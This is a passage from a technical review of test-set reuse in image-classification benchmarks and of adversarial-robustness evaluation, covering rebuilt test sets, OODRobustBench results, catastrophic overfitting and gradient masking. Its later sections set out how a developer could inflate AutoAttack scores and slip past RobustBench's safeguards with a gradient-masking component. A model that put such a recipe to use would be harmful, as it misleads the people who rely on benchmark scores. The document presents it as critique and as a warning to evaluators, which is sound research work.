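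### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* to find out whether a decade of reuse had spoiled the original. The same question was open for ImageNet. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images that search engines had returned for some 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common per class, which together cover more than 95% of the data set. The exact keywords matter, since the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One researcher then picked about 9,000 unused images for these keywords, following the original instructions to annotators, and a second removed doubtful ones. They sampled from the rest to match the original mix of keywords, and removed near-duplicates of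 any CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was final. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr and collected pictures from a similar period to the originals. They asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which pictures contained a given object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, which is a fair guide to how easy the image is. The researchers estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the original set and drew ten new images per class to match, producing the 10,000 images known as ImageNetV2.

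Every model did worse on the new images. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. Yet the models kept almost the same order. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the oldest kind of model stayed last. A straight line fits the results closely:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad A(T')\approx 1.69\,A(T)-72.7\qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad A(T')\approx 1.11\,A(T)-20.2$$

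Both are in percentage points, where T is the old test set and T′ is the new one. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet.

### Why the slope matters

If two CIFAR-10 models score 90% and 95% on the old images, and 2 of the 5 points between them came from tuning on those images, the gain would shrink to 3 points on a fresh sample of the same kind. A line through many such pairs, plotting new accuracy against old, would have a slope of 0.6. If all recent progress had been tuning, the line would be flat. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted instead puts the two models at 79.4% and 87.9% on new images, a gain of 8.5 points.

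Much of the slope of 1.69 comes from the accuracy scale rather than from better models being more robust to new images. When two models score 96% and 98%, there is little room for a gap between them, and a harder test set leaves more. The better models lost fewer points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by larger factors. In their 2018 study, Recht and colleagues noted that error rates roughly tripled for some of the most accurate models and rose by factors of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler ones.

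In a simple model by Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and a bell curve relates the two to the chance of a correct label. The probit function converts an accuracy into a position on that curve, measured in standard deviations. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and their difficulties are spread as widely as those of the old images, every classifier's position moves by the same distance, whatever its accuracy.

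| CIFAR-10 model | Old images | New images | Drop | Errors multiplied by | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
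| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

The accuracies come from Recht and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The shift is nearly the same for a state-of-the-art network from 2018 and for random features, a method from before deep networks became dominant. If heavier tuning had inflated the later scores, the shift should grow toward the top of the table, but it doesn't. A harder set of images is enough to explain the pattern.

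Tuning might have caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, which would lower the line without changing its slope. Recht and colleagues say they cannot rule this out from their data.

### A bias in the replication itself

For ImageNet, a more specific explanation of the drop is how the images were chosen. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of images, all with correct labels. Choosing the images that workers selected most often raised average accuracy 2.1 points above the original test set, while matching the original selection frequencies lowered it by 11.8. Small differences in how people pick images therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

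*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise had biased the matching of Flickr images to ImageNet images. About ten workers had judged each image, so its selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The score could not separate a mediocre Flickr picture that scored high by chance from a good ImageNet picture with the same score. The raw Flickr pool contained more mediocre pictures than ImageNet, so some were selected because their scores were too high. The paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged ones by flipping each coin ten times. Some fair coins land heads every time and get matched with rigged ones.

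Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 images, where Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the noise, they attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average accuracy drop to the difference in selection frequency. The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from other differences between the two sets, tuning on the old images, or both, and their method cannot separate these causes.

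The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. This weakens the evidence against tuning, because a slope of 0.92, the low end of that range, could mean that about a twelfth of each gain fails to carry over. Even that slope is far from the flat line that heavy overfitting would produce.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle avoids the problem of imitating a distribution by splitting each competition's test set into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If the split is random, any systematic difference between the two scores is due to overfitting to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions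 each.

A speech-recognition contest showed little overfitting, even though participants made 24,263 submissions against a public test set of only 3,171 examples. For a contest of that size, the formula for models fixed in advance allows an error of 4.7 points, and in the worst case, when participants adapt their models to earlier scores, the error could be any size. Among the top tenth of submissions, the public and private scores differed by about a point, and the private scores were higher.

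The clearest sign of overfitting came from a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples. The best entries scored about a point higher on the public part than on the private part, at accuracies near 55%. This gap is larger than the sampling error of a single model, about 0.2 points, but within the 1.1 points that the formula allows for that many models chosen in advance. Roelofs and colleagues ran a stricter statistical test and found more differences between public and private scores than chance should produce, mostly among the top entries. They caution that many submissions were near copies of each other, so one chance difference could show up many times.

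Five of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy had larger gaps between public and private accuracy. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not split the data at random, and participants could exploit the difference. Another used brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had between 90 and 209 examples. The study's strongest counterexamples therefore come from badly built or tiny test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

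### Why reuse did so little harm

Part of the answer is that the classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Mania and colleagues took the 66 ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues' study and measured, for each pair, the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. This share averaged 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

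Agreement between models matters because the union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score and ignores any overlap. Two models that make identical mistakes get misleading scores on the same test sets, so they count as one. The majority-vote trick, by contrast, relies on lists of predictions whose mistakes are unrelated.

With 50,000 images and a tolerance of 1 point, the simple formula above allows testing about 550 models. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy allows 257,397, and taking the measured agreement into account allows about four times that number. Mania and colleagues found still more agreement on CIFAR-10 among models produced by an automatic search for network designs, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Those models agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent. Taking this agreement into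 account increased the number of models allowed ten- to twelvefold.

These gains are smaller than they look, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, and a fourfold increase changes it very little. Mania and colleagues reach a hundred million models under an extra assumption, but 1,000 rounds of unrestricted feedback on 10,000 images could lead to so many possible models that the count has almost 4,000 digits. Similarity between models explains why ordinary practice is safer than the worst case, but it does not cover the worst case itself. Mania and colleagues expect similarity to combine with other factors, such as researchers' Ladder-like habits and the larger number of classes in image data sets, which appears to make test sets harder to overfit.

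More recent work has shifted its focus from single scores to rankings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a research culture in which researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best on a benchmark. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) discusses common complaints about this culture, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time and that the scores then give a skewed picture of what models can do. According to the bookseller Agenda Bookshop's description, Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, more than by measuring any one of them. The replications fit this view well, since scores fell by as much as 15 points while the models' order barely changed.

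Replacing a fixed test set may not solve the problem either. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which alternate between training models and collecting new examples that the models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

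### What carries over to robust accuracy

Under a fixed attack with fixed random choices, each test image is either classified correctly or not. The score is therefore an average of zeros and ones, and the mathematics of test-set reuse applies as it does to ordinary accuracy. The 2.3-point bound for 1,000 models holds for accuracy under AutoAttack, but it does not limit the attack gap. Sampling error is also larger at the lower accuracies seen under attack, with the standard deviation of a score about twice as large at 70% accuracy as at 95%.

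Two conditions that probably protected ordinary accuracy plausibly hold for robustness leaderboards too. Defenses on RobustBench mostly use variants of adversarial training, so they may well share many mistakes, though Mania and colleagues measured only ordinary classifiers. Feedback also takes much more computation, because AutoAttack runs at least 1,000 gradient steps on each image that survives, while ordinary accuracy needs one run of the model per image. Developers therefore have reason to check the full score less often. They can still compare variants with a faster PGD attack on the same images, and each comparison reveals some information about those images.

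Recht and colleagues suggested that reuse did little harm partly because researchers could only choose among models that standard methods produce from a fixed training set. That condition holds less well on RobustBench, where the first-place CIFAR-10 network also used synthetic images. This widens the range of models that developers can choose from, although there is no sign that it has led to more tuning on the test images.

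The argument from the slope applies only partly to robust accuracy. Recht and colleagues included one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell almost exactly on the line through the other models, but this was its clean accuracy, not its accuracy under attack. Unlike a gain in ordinary accuracy, a gain in measured robust accuracy may not be real progress even if it reappears on new images. Suppose an early defense scores 60% under AutoAttack and has an exact robust accuracy of 58%, while a later one scores 70% but has an exact figure of 60%. If every figure fell by 8 points on harder new images, the measured scores would be 52% and 62%. The slope would be 1 and the ranking would be unchanged, although the later defense is only 2 points more robust than the earlier one.

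## Whether robustness rankings hold on new and shifted data

Recht and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy fell on new images while the order of the models hardly changed. Researchers can repeat the comparison for robust accuracy by running the same attack on the old and new images. This can show whether a high rank depends on the particular 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, but it cannot reveal an attack gap.

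### RobustBench's own check

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the networks in their Model Zoo, using three variants of CIFAR-10: the rebuilt test set CIFAR-10.1; CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs; and CIFAR-10-C, the original test images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. They report that robustness persists on all three and correlates highly with robustness on CIFAR-10. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient.

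The sample was also narrow. The website of OODRobustBench, a later and much larger benchmark, counts 39 models in this analysis, all residual networks of two closely related designs. OODRobustBench argues that a linear trend among such similar models is unsurprising and a poor basis for predicting how others will do. The plots also include an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy on every data set. Such an outlier raises a correlation but gives no information about the order of the leading models.

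### A larger test with a cheaper attack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models in *OODRobustBench*. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the other 519 themselves, using 20 network designs and a fixed range of training recipes. Most are CIFAR-10 models (396 trained for L-infinity and 239 for L2), and 56 are ImageNet models.

The benchmark covers two kinds of change. In a data shift, the images change and the attacker's limits stay the same. The 23 data shifts are four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. A threat shift keeps the original test images but gives the attacker limits that the model was not trained for. Of the six threat shifts, one uses a larger L-infinity budget and one switches to L2. The other four allow colour changes (ReColor), small spatial distortions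 (StAdv), or any change that scores as small under a learned measure of visual similarity (PPGD and LPA). Each model went through 86 tests, one on the original images, 79 under data shifts and six under threat shifts, for a total of about 60,700 across all models.

Li and colleagues used MM5, a gradient attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack would have been too slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to evaluate a single mid-sized CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, so the 75 corrupted test sets alone could take more than a month per model. On the public RobustBench models, robust accuracy was on average 0.16 points higher under MM5 than under AutoAttack. Two models had larger gaps, and for those the researchers switched to a stronger version of the attack. They also compared the two attacks on ten models under data shifts, where the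 gap was at most 0.4 points. MM5 is thus a good stand-in for AutoAttack, but both attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

### Close replications and heavier shifts

Robust accuracy fell under every group of shifts. CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity robustness lost an average of 18 percentage points under data shifts and 18 under threat shifts. L2 models lost 20 and 42 points, and ImageNet models lost 27 and 22. These averages combine mild and severe shifts. Among the L-infinity models, Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average, fog by 30, and CIFAR-10-R by 38. Li and colleagues made CIFAR-10-R by shrinking paintings, cartoons and other artistic renderings of ImageNet objects.

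The models mostly kept their order. For most shifts, a straight line fits the relationship between old and new scores well. The expected scores in the table below are calculated from the slopes and intercepts that Li and colleagues report for the L-infinity models. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Test | Slope | Model with 50% before | Model with 70% before | R² |
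|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | 34.9% | 52.5% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10-R | 0.25 | 7.9% | 12.9% | 0.93 |
| 15 corruptions, averaged | 0.79 | 35.3% | 51.1% | 0.98 |
| Larger budget and other norm, averaged | 0.66 | 46.1% | 59.3% | 0.98 |
| Four other threat shifts, averaged | 0.37 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 0.62 |

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are the most relevant test sets for studying test-set reuse because they were rebuilt from the same source as CIFAR-10 to imitate its images, with no deliberate changes. Robust accuracy on both follows the original scores almost exactly, with an R² of 0.99. The R² is also 0.99 for CINIC-10, snow, brightness and pixelation. It is between 0.94 and 0.98 for frost, JPEG compression, fog, elastic distortion, and defocus, zoom and motion blur. It falls to 0.92 for contrast, glass blur and shot noise, 0.86 for Gaussian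 noise and 0.81 for impulse noise.

The fit varies more across threat shifts. It is 0.98 for an L-infinity budget of 12/255, 0.83 for colour changes and 0.74 for L2, but only 0.29 for PPGD, 0.10 for StAdv and 0.02 for LPA. A CIFAR-10 model's RobustBench score therefore barely predicts how well it resists spatial distortions or LPA's perceptually small changes.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues again found an R² above 0.9 for most data shifts. They name ImageNet-A, photographs picked because ordinary networks got them wrong, as the weak fit, not the rebuilt test set ImageNetV2. The benchmark's overall ImageNet score is a poor guide to ImageNetV2, which makes up only one eighth of the data-shift average. The best ImageNet model fell from 59.8% to 23.6% on that average, which mostly measures corruption, art and odd viewpoints.

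The trend in ordinary accuracy did not guarantee the one in robustness. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy, and among the CIFAR-10 models, ordinary accuracy on the old images did not predict robust accuracy on the new ones. The fit also depends on which models are included. When Li and colleagues kept only published L2 networks, R² barely changed on CIFAR-10.1 (0.99, compared with 0.98 for all their L2 networks) but fell from 0.94 to 0.45 under Gaussian noise.

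### Two large jumps in rank

A few models' rankings changed substantially. The table gives robust accuracies for some of the L-infinity models. "Overall" is the mean of the data-shift and threat-shift scores.

| Model | Original test | Data shifts | Threat shifts | Overall | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al., 2023 | 70.8% | 44.5% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 → 2 |
| Bai et al., 2023 | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 2 → 1 |
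| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022 | 61.0% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 22 → 57 |
| Pang et al., 2020 | 53.8% | 32.5% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 → 3 |
| Wong et al., 2020 | 43.3% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 111 → 112 |

Pang's network rose 67 places entirely because of the threat shifts. Under those shifts, it scored 16.2 points above the trend predicted from its original score, while under data shifts it scored 0.7 points below the trend. Li and colleagues credit the training method, hypersphere embedding, and call it promising.

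However, part of that gain may come from weak attacks. The unusual threat models aren't tested with an ensemble like AutoAttack, so a network that happens to resist one attack algorithm looks robust. Croce and colleagues measured an average mismatch of about 70 points between the confidence and accuracy of Pang's network, against an average of 21 for the robust models. The scale of a network's outputs can decide whether an attack works, as it did for cross-entropy. A network by Ding and colleagues, which also beat the threat-shift trend by more than 10 points, is one of the two models on which MM5 fell short of AutoAttack. These facts don't prove that the gains are false. Checking that would require stronger attacks under the same threat models.

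Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's network fell to rank 57 because of noise. It lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, where the average model lost 9, 12 and 8. With average losses on these three, its overall score would have been about 1.6 points higher, which would place it near rank 30. Li and colleagues saw similar but milder drops in some other models, including ones trained with heavy image augmentation, but do not explain why this network lost so much. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's L2 network moved only from tenth to ninth in the L2 ranking.

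### Why the best models lose the most points

Li and colleagues found that models that are more robust on the original test lose more robustness under shift. The top network in the table loses 30.6 points overall, and Wong's network loses 18.3. Li and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. Tuning on the test images would produce the same pattern, since the developers who tuned hardest for a high score would see the largest drops on new images.

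But tuning on the test images cannot explain two thirds of the difference between these networks. The top network loses 16.5 points more than Wong's under threat shifts and 8.3 points more under data shifts. Threat shifts use the original CIFAR-10 images, so the network keeps any advantage from tuning on those images. The difference is that the attacker's limits no longer match the limits the network trained for.

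The remaining difference looks smaller in relative terms. Under data shifts, the top network loses 37% of its robust accuracy and Wong's loses 41%. If every model lost the same share, the most robust would lose the most percentage points even without overfitting.

Harder images could also produce a slope below 1 for robust accuracy without any overfitting. The model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues used to explain their slope of 1.69 for ordinary accuracy implies a slope below 1 for lower scores. Shifting every classifier by the same distance on the probit scale lowers accuracy by only a few points near 100% and by the most points around 50%. Better classifiers therefore lose fewer points in ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy, which lies between 85% and 98%, but more points in robust accuracy, which mostly lies between 30% and 60%.

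The next table compares these explanations on CIFAR-10.1, the cleanest test. Both hypothetical columns are set to match the fitted line for a model that scores 50% on the old images.

| Old images | Fitted line | If all models lose the same share | If the new images are harder by a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
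| 60% | 40.6% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| 70% | 48.8% | 45.4% | 52.7% |

Up to 50% robust accuracy on the old images, the fitted line nearly matches what harder images alone would produce. At 70% it is 3.9 points lower. Tuning could explain some of that gap, but the difference could equally come from fitting a straight line to a curve. Only 21 models in the ranking score above 61% on the old images, so the many weaker models determine the line. Li and colleagues extend their lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the old images and predict that it would reach only 66% under data shifts. If the true relation bends upward, as it does for ordinary accuracy, that prediction is too low. *OODRobustBench* (2024), the conference version of the study, repeats the conclusion that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. That may be right for fog or artistic renderings,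 where the slopes are very low, but it is much less certain for CIFAR-10.1.

Several comparisons could separate tuning from the innocent explanations, including one by date, like the one Recht and colleagues made for ordinary accuracy. If tuning is the cause, later models should do worse on CIFAR-10.1 than earlier models with the same score on the original test set. A constant share or a harder test set would not produce this difference.

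The 519 models that Li and colleagues trained themselves offer a control group. These models were trained from preset recipes with a limited search for the best settings, whereas published networks often go through long rounds of development on the same benchmark. If published networks score lower on the new or shifted data than home-trained models with the same original score, that points to tuning on the benchmark. Li and colleagues fit one line through both groups, which does not test for this gap. The high R² for published networks alone does not test for it either, because a line can fit perfectly at any slope. The comparison would also have to cover only the range of original scores where both groups have models.

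The most direct test for tuning would use a new set of images exactly as hard as the old ones, so that any loss in robust accuracy would come from tuning rather than difficulty. Nobody has such a set for CIFAR-10, and the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2 shows that difficulty is hard to match even when researchers try.

### Overlap with the training images

New images are a fair test only if the model has not trained on them. In the 2021 table by Croce and colleagues, 12 of the 20 best CIFAR-10 entries under L-infinity used extra training data, often a set that Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019. That set comes from Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

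Overlap between the extra images and either test set can bias the comparison. If the extra images include copies of CIFAR-10 test images, the old score is too high, and the drop on new images looks like tuning. Copies of CIFAR-10.1 images would instead make the new score too high and hide any tuning.

The precautions against overlap between test and training images are incomplete. Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images when they built CIFAR-10.1, but they could not remove images that other researchers would later add to their training sets. Li and colleagues dropped the 20,000 CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10's test set. At least half of those must be training images, because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. Croce and colleagues do not mention leaving them out of their own CINIC-10 test, so the correlation they found there may come partly from comparing CIFAR-10 with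 itself. Neither Li's team nor Croce's describes checking whether the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 include any of the extra images used for training.

A comparison in Li and colleagues' appendix is an indirect test of whether copies of test images helped models on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. It covers three versions of one large network by Gowal and colleagues, trained with no extra data, with synthetic images, and with the real images from Carmon and colleagues. Their robust accuracy was 57.2%, 66.2% and 66.0% on the original test, and 35.9%, 42.8% and 42.6% under data shifts. If copies had helped, the version with real images should have gained an edge over the synthetic one. These two test sets make up a quarter of the data-shift average, so a 2-point advantage on both would add half a point to it. Relative to the trend, the version with real images was 0.03 points behind. Other differences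 between the two training sets could mask a small effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

The network that led RobustBench in April 2026 would make a useful next test. It scored 73.7% on the original images, above every L-infinity model in Li and colleagues' ranking. It was also trained on synthetic images, which carry less risk of overlap if the generator saw only CIFAR-10's training set. The fitted line predicts a score of about 52% on CIFAR-10.1, whereas harder images alone would lower the score only to about 57%. With 2,000 images, the standard deviation of such a score is about 1.1 points, so a single run could distinguish the two predictions. A score near 57% would leave little of the drop for tuning to explain, but if the score were near 52%, the comparison by date would still be needed to find the cause of the extra drop.

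## How a defense can beat a fixed attack suite without being robust

Testing a defense on new images cannot reveal an attack gap. Researchers have studied how large a gap can get by deliberately building defenses that have one and by observing gaps that form by accident during training. The simplest case is a network trained on a single-step attack.

### Training on one step

Madry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified almost every FGSM image correctly but no PGD images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast is better than free*, 2020) worked out when this happens. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, varying only the starting point and size of the single FGSM step, then attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

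| FGSM starts from | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training on seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups gave 50.69% and took more than five times as long.

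Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed networks were trained on too narrow a range of perturbations. A step of 8 from the original image changes nearly every colour value by exactly 8, up or down. A step of 16 does the same from any starting point. For example, a value that starts at −5 and moves up reaches 11, and the projection clips it back to the limit of 8. With a random start and a step of 8, the same value ends at 3, and about half of all values end inside the limits. The failed networks therefore learned to resist only changes of exactly the full budget. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a failed network, the perturbations that fooled it tended to lie between zero and the limit, while those for a successfully trained network clustered near the limit.

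The failure is also sudden. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images), a reasonably robust network drops to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its own training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In the run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around epoch 13, when PGD accuracy collapsed on the test images just as FGSM accuracy jumped on both the training and the test images. Because the FGSM gains carried over to the test images, the network had overfitted the attack rather than memorised its training images. The same paper shows the collapse with another single-step attack, so the cause is not specific to FGSM.

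*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) summarises a different explanation, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered in 2020. One gradient step finds a good perturbation only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the allowed region. When the loss surface curves, the single step misses the perturbations that would fool the network, so the network no longer trains on them. Their remedy penalises networks whose gradients point in different directions at nearby points. It prevents the collapse, but the extra computation can use up most of the time that single-step training saves. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) describes a faster method that learns where the step should start. It took a third of the time of full PGD training and reached 52.81% accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD, compared with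 53.33% for full PGD training.

Anyone who runs a better attack can detect catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues detected it by running five steps of PGD on one small batch of training images after each epoch. Stopping training when it appeared left the network that started from the original image with 38.86% robust accuracy and the one with the 16/255 step with 40.38%. AutoAttack should expose a collapsed network just as easily, since two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD. A defense that beats the whole suite has to stop both its gradient attacks and Square Attack.

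### A recipe for beating AutoAttack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, although nearly all of the developers claimed to have tested theirs with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Reviewers objected that AutoAttack, published the same year, was a counterexample.

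Tramèr and his co-authors replied that AutoAttack is a strong baseline but supports their claim. For example, it left Xiao and colleagues' defense with 19% robust accuracy, which Tramèr's team reduced to zero with their own attack. AutoAttack also applies only to standard classifiers, while five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial examples, and for those the hard part is choosing what the attack should optimise. Tramèr's team then described how someone could fool the suite by starting with a defense on which FAB and Square Attack, which they call the query-based attacks, already fail, and adding a component that masks gradients, such as a rounding layer, so that PGD fails too. The defense would then score high robustness on AutoAttack, although an adaptive attack could easily get around the new component.

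The recipe rests on several premises, and Croce and Hein's results for each separate attack allow a check on some of them.

FAB and Square Attack can both do badly on the same network. A network by Chan and colleagues has 93.79% clean accuracy, 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack and 58.13% under FAB. Even if the two attacks broke entirely different images, the network would still classify at least 35.8% of the test images correctly under both. The full suite reduced accuracy to 0.26%, so almost all of that apparent robustness was false, and only the APGD attacks revealed it.

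Tramèr's team wrongly called FAB query-based. FAB needs the gradients of the logits, so a layer with zero gradient blocks both it and APGD, which makes the recipe easier to follow. The developer then only needs a network on which Square Attack does badly, such as one by Pang and colleagues from 2019. That network's accuracy was 93.44% on clean inputs and 88.55% under Square Attack, although FAB reduced it to 0.06%.

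Croce and Hein's figures also give a rough idea of how much the recipe could gain on each network. If the added layer stops all three gradient attacks and Square Attack does as well as before, the AutoAttack score rises to the Square Attack score.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al., 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 66.63% | 7.1 |
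| Madry et al., 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 53.10% | 9.1 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 89.98% | 36.64% | 59.12% | 22.5 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.82% | 26.93% | 66.77% | 39.8 |
| Chan et al., 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% | 71.43% | 71.2 |
| Pang et al., 2019 (budget 0.02) | 93.44% | 0.00% | 88.55% | 88.6 |

The weakest networks could gain the most. For Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, accuracy under Square Attack is already within about nine points of accuracy under the full suite. Chan's network, which has almost no robustness, would overtake Carmon's, which scored highest at that budget in the first test of AutoAttack.

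The assumption that Square Attack does as well as before is the least certain part. A fine rounding layer barely changes the network's outputs, so it should hardly affect an attack that uses only outputs. A coarse one could make Square Attack better or worse. Tramèr's team described the recipe but reported no experiment.

RobustBench's rules exclude networks with zero gradients, including those with a rounding layer. Square Attack would also remove at least 4.9 points in every row of the table, enough to trigger the warning flag. To avoid both safeguards, a developer would need a component with ordinary, nonzero gradients and some way of stopping Square Attack.

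### A front end with misleading gradients

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) came across both ingredients and reported them in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* as a warning about automatic evaluation. They froze the weights of a trained classifier and put a small denoising network in front of it. This network consists of ordinary convolution layers with a skip connection, which carries the input image past the layers and combines it with their output. Every part is differentiable, and engineers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow.

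Boytsov and colleagues then trained only the front end on PGD images, with a learning rate of around 0.000001 and for at most one epoch. A robust CIFAR-10 network typically needs dozens of epochs at a much higher learning rate. After this training, the front end still passes images through almost unchanged, and the combined network keeps the classifier's clean accuracy, but gradient attacks mostly stop working. The recipe worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several kinds of classifier.

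A standard, undefended ResNet-18 behind the front end had 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy only to 88%, and APGD and FAB together lowered it to 75%. Without the front end, the same PGD attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

They attribute this to gradient masking, but of an unusual kind. They checked for numerical faults and found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient values were close to zero. The gradients were there, but with more extreme values than in an ordinary network. A toy function shows how a component can be almost invisible in its output and still ruin the gradient:

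$$f(x)=x+0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

This function never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11. An attacker who follows the slope often moves in the wrong direction. The DLR loss doesn't help, because it corrects the gradient's scale but not its direction. FAB has the same problem because it relies on the same slope. Boytsov and colleagues did not establish that their front end works like this toy function, but the extreme gradient values would be consistent with that.

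The front end leaves the image almost unchanged, so an attacker who knows about it can compute the gradient of the bare classifier and use that to perturb the image for the combined network. This method, a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), lowered accuracy on the ResNet-18 to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, in which they built adversarial images for the bare classifier with APGD and passed them to the combined network.

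Square Attack needs no gradients, and the combined network's outputs are nearly the same as the bare classifier's, so the attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 1%. It was much less effective when the classifier behind the front end had some real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues tested one that they had adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. At the usual test budget of 8/255, all the gradient attacks in the suite together lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%. Square Attack lowered it to 41.0% and the transfer attack to 15.2%, so AutoAttack overstated the network's robustness by at least 25.8 points on their sample of 500 images. This is close to Tramèr's recipe, with a differentiable component in place of the rounding layer. RobustBench's rules on zero gradients and random outputs would not exclude the network, although the further 51-point drop under Square Attack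 would trigger the flag.

### Defeating Square Attack with a random choice

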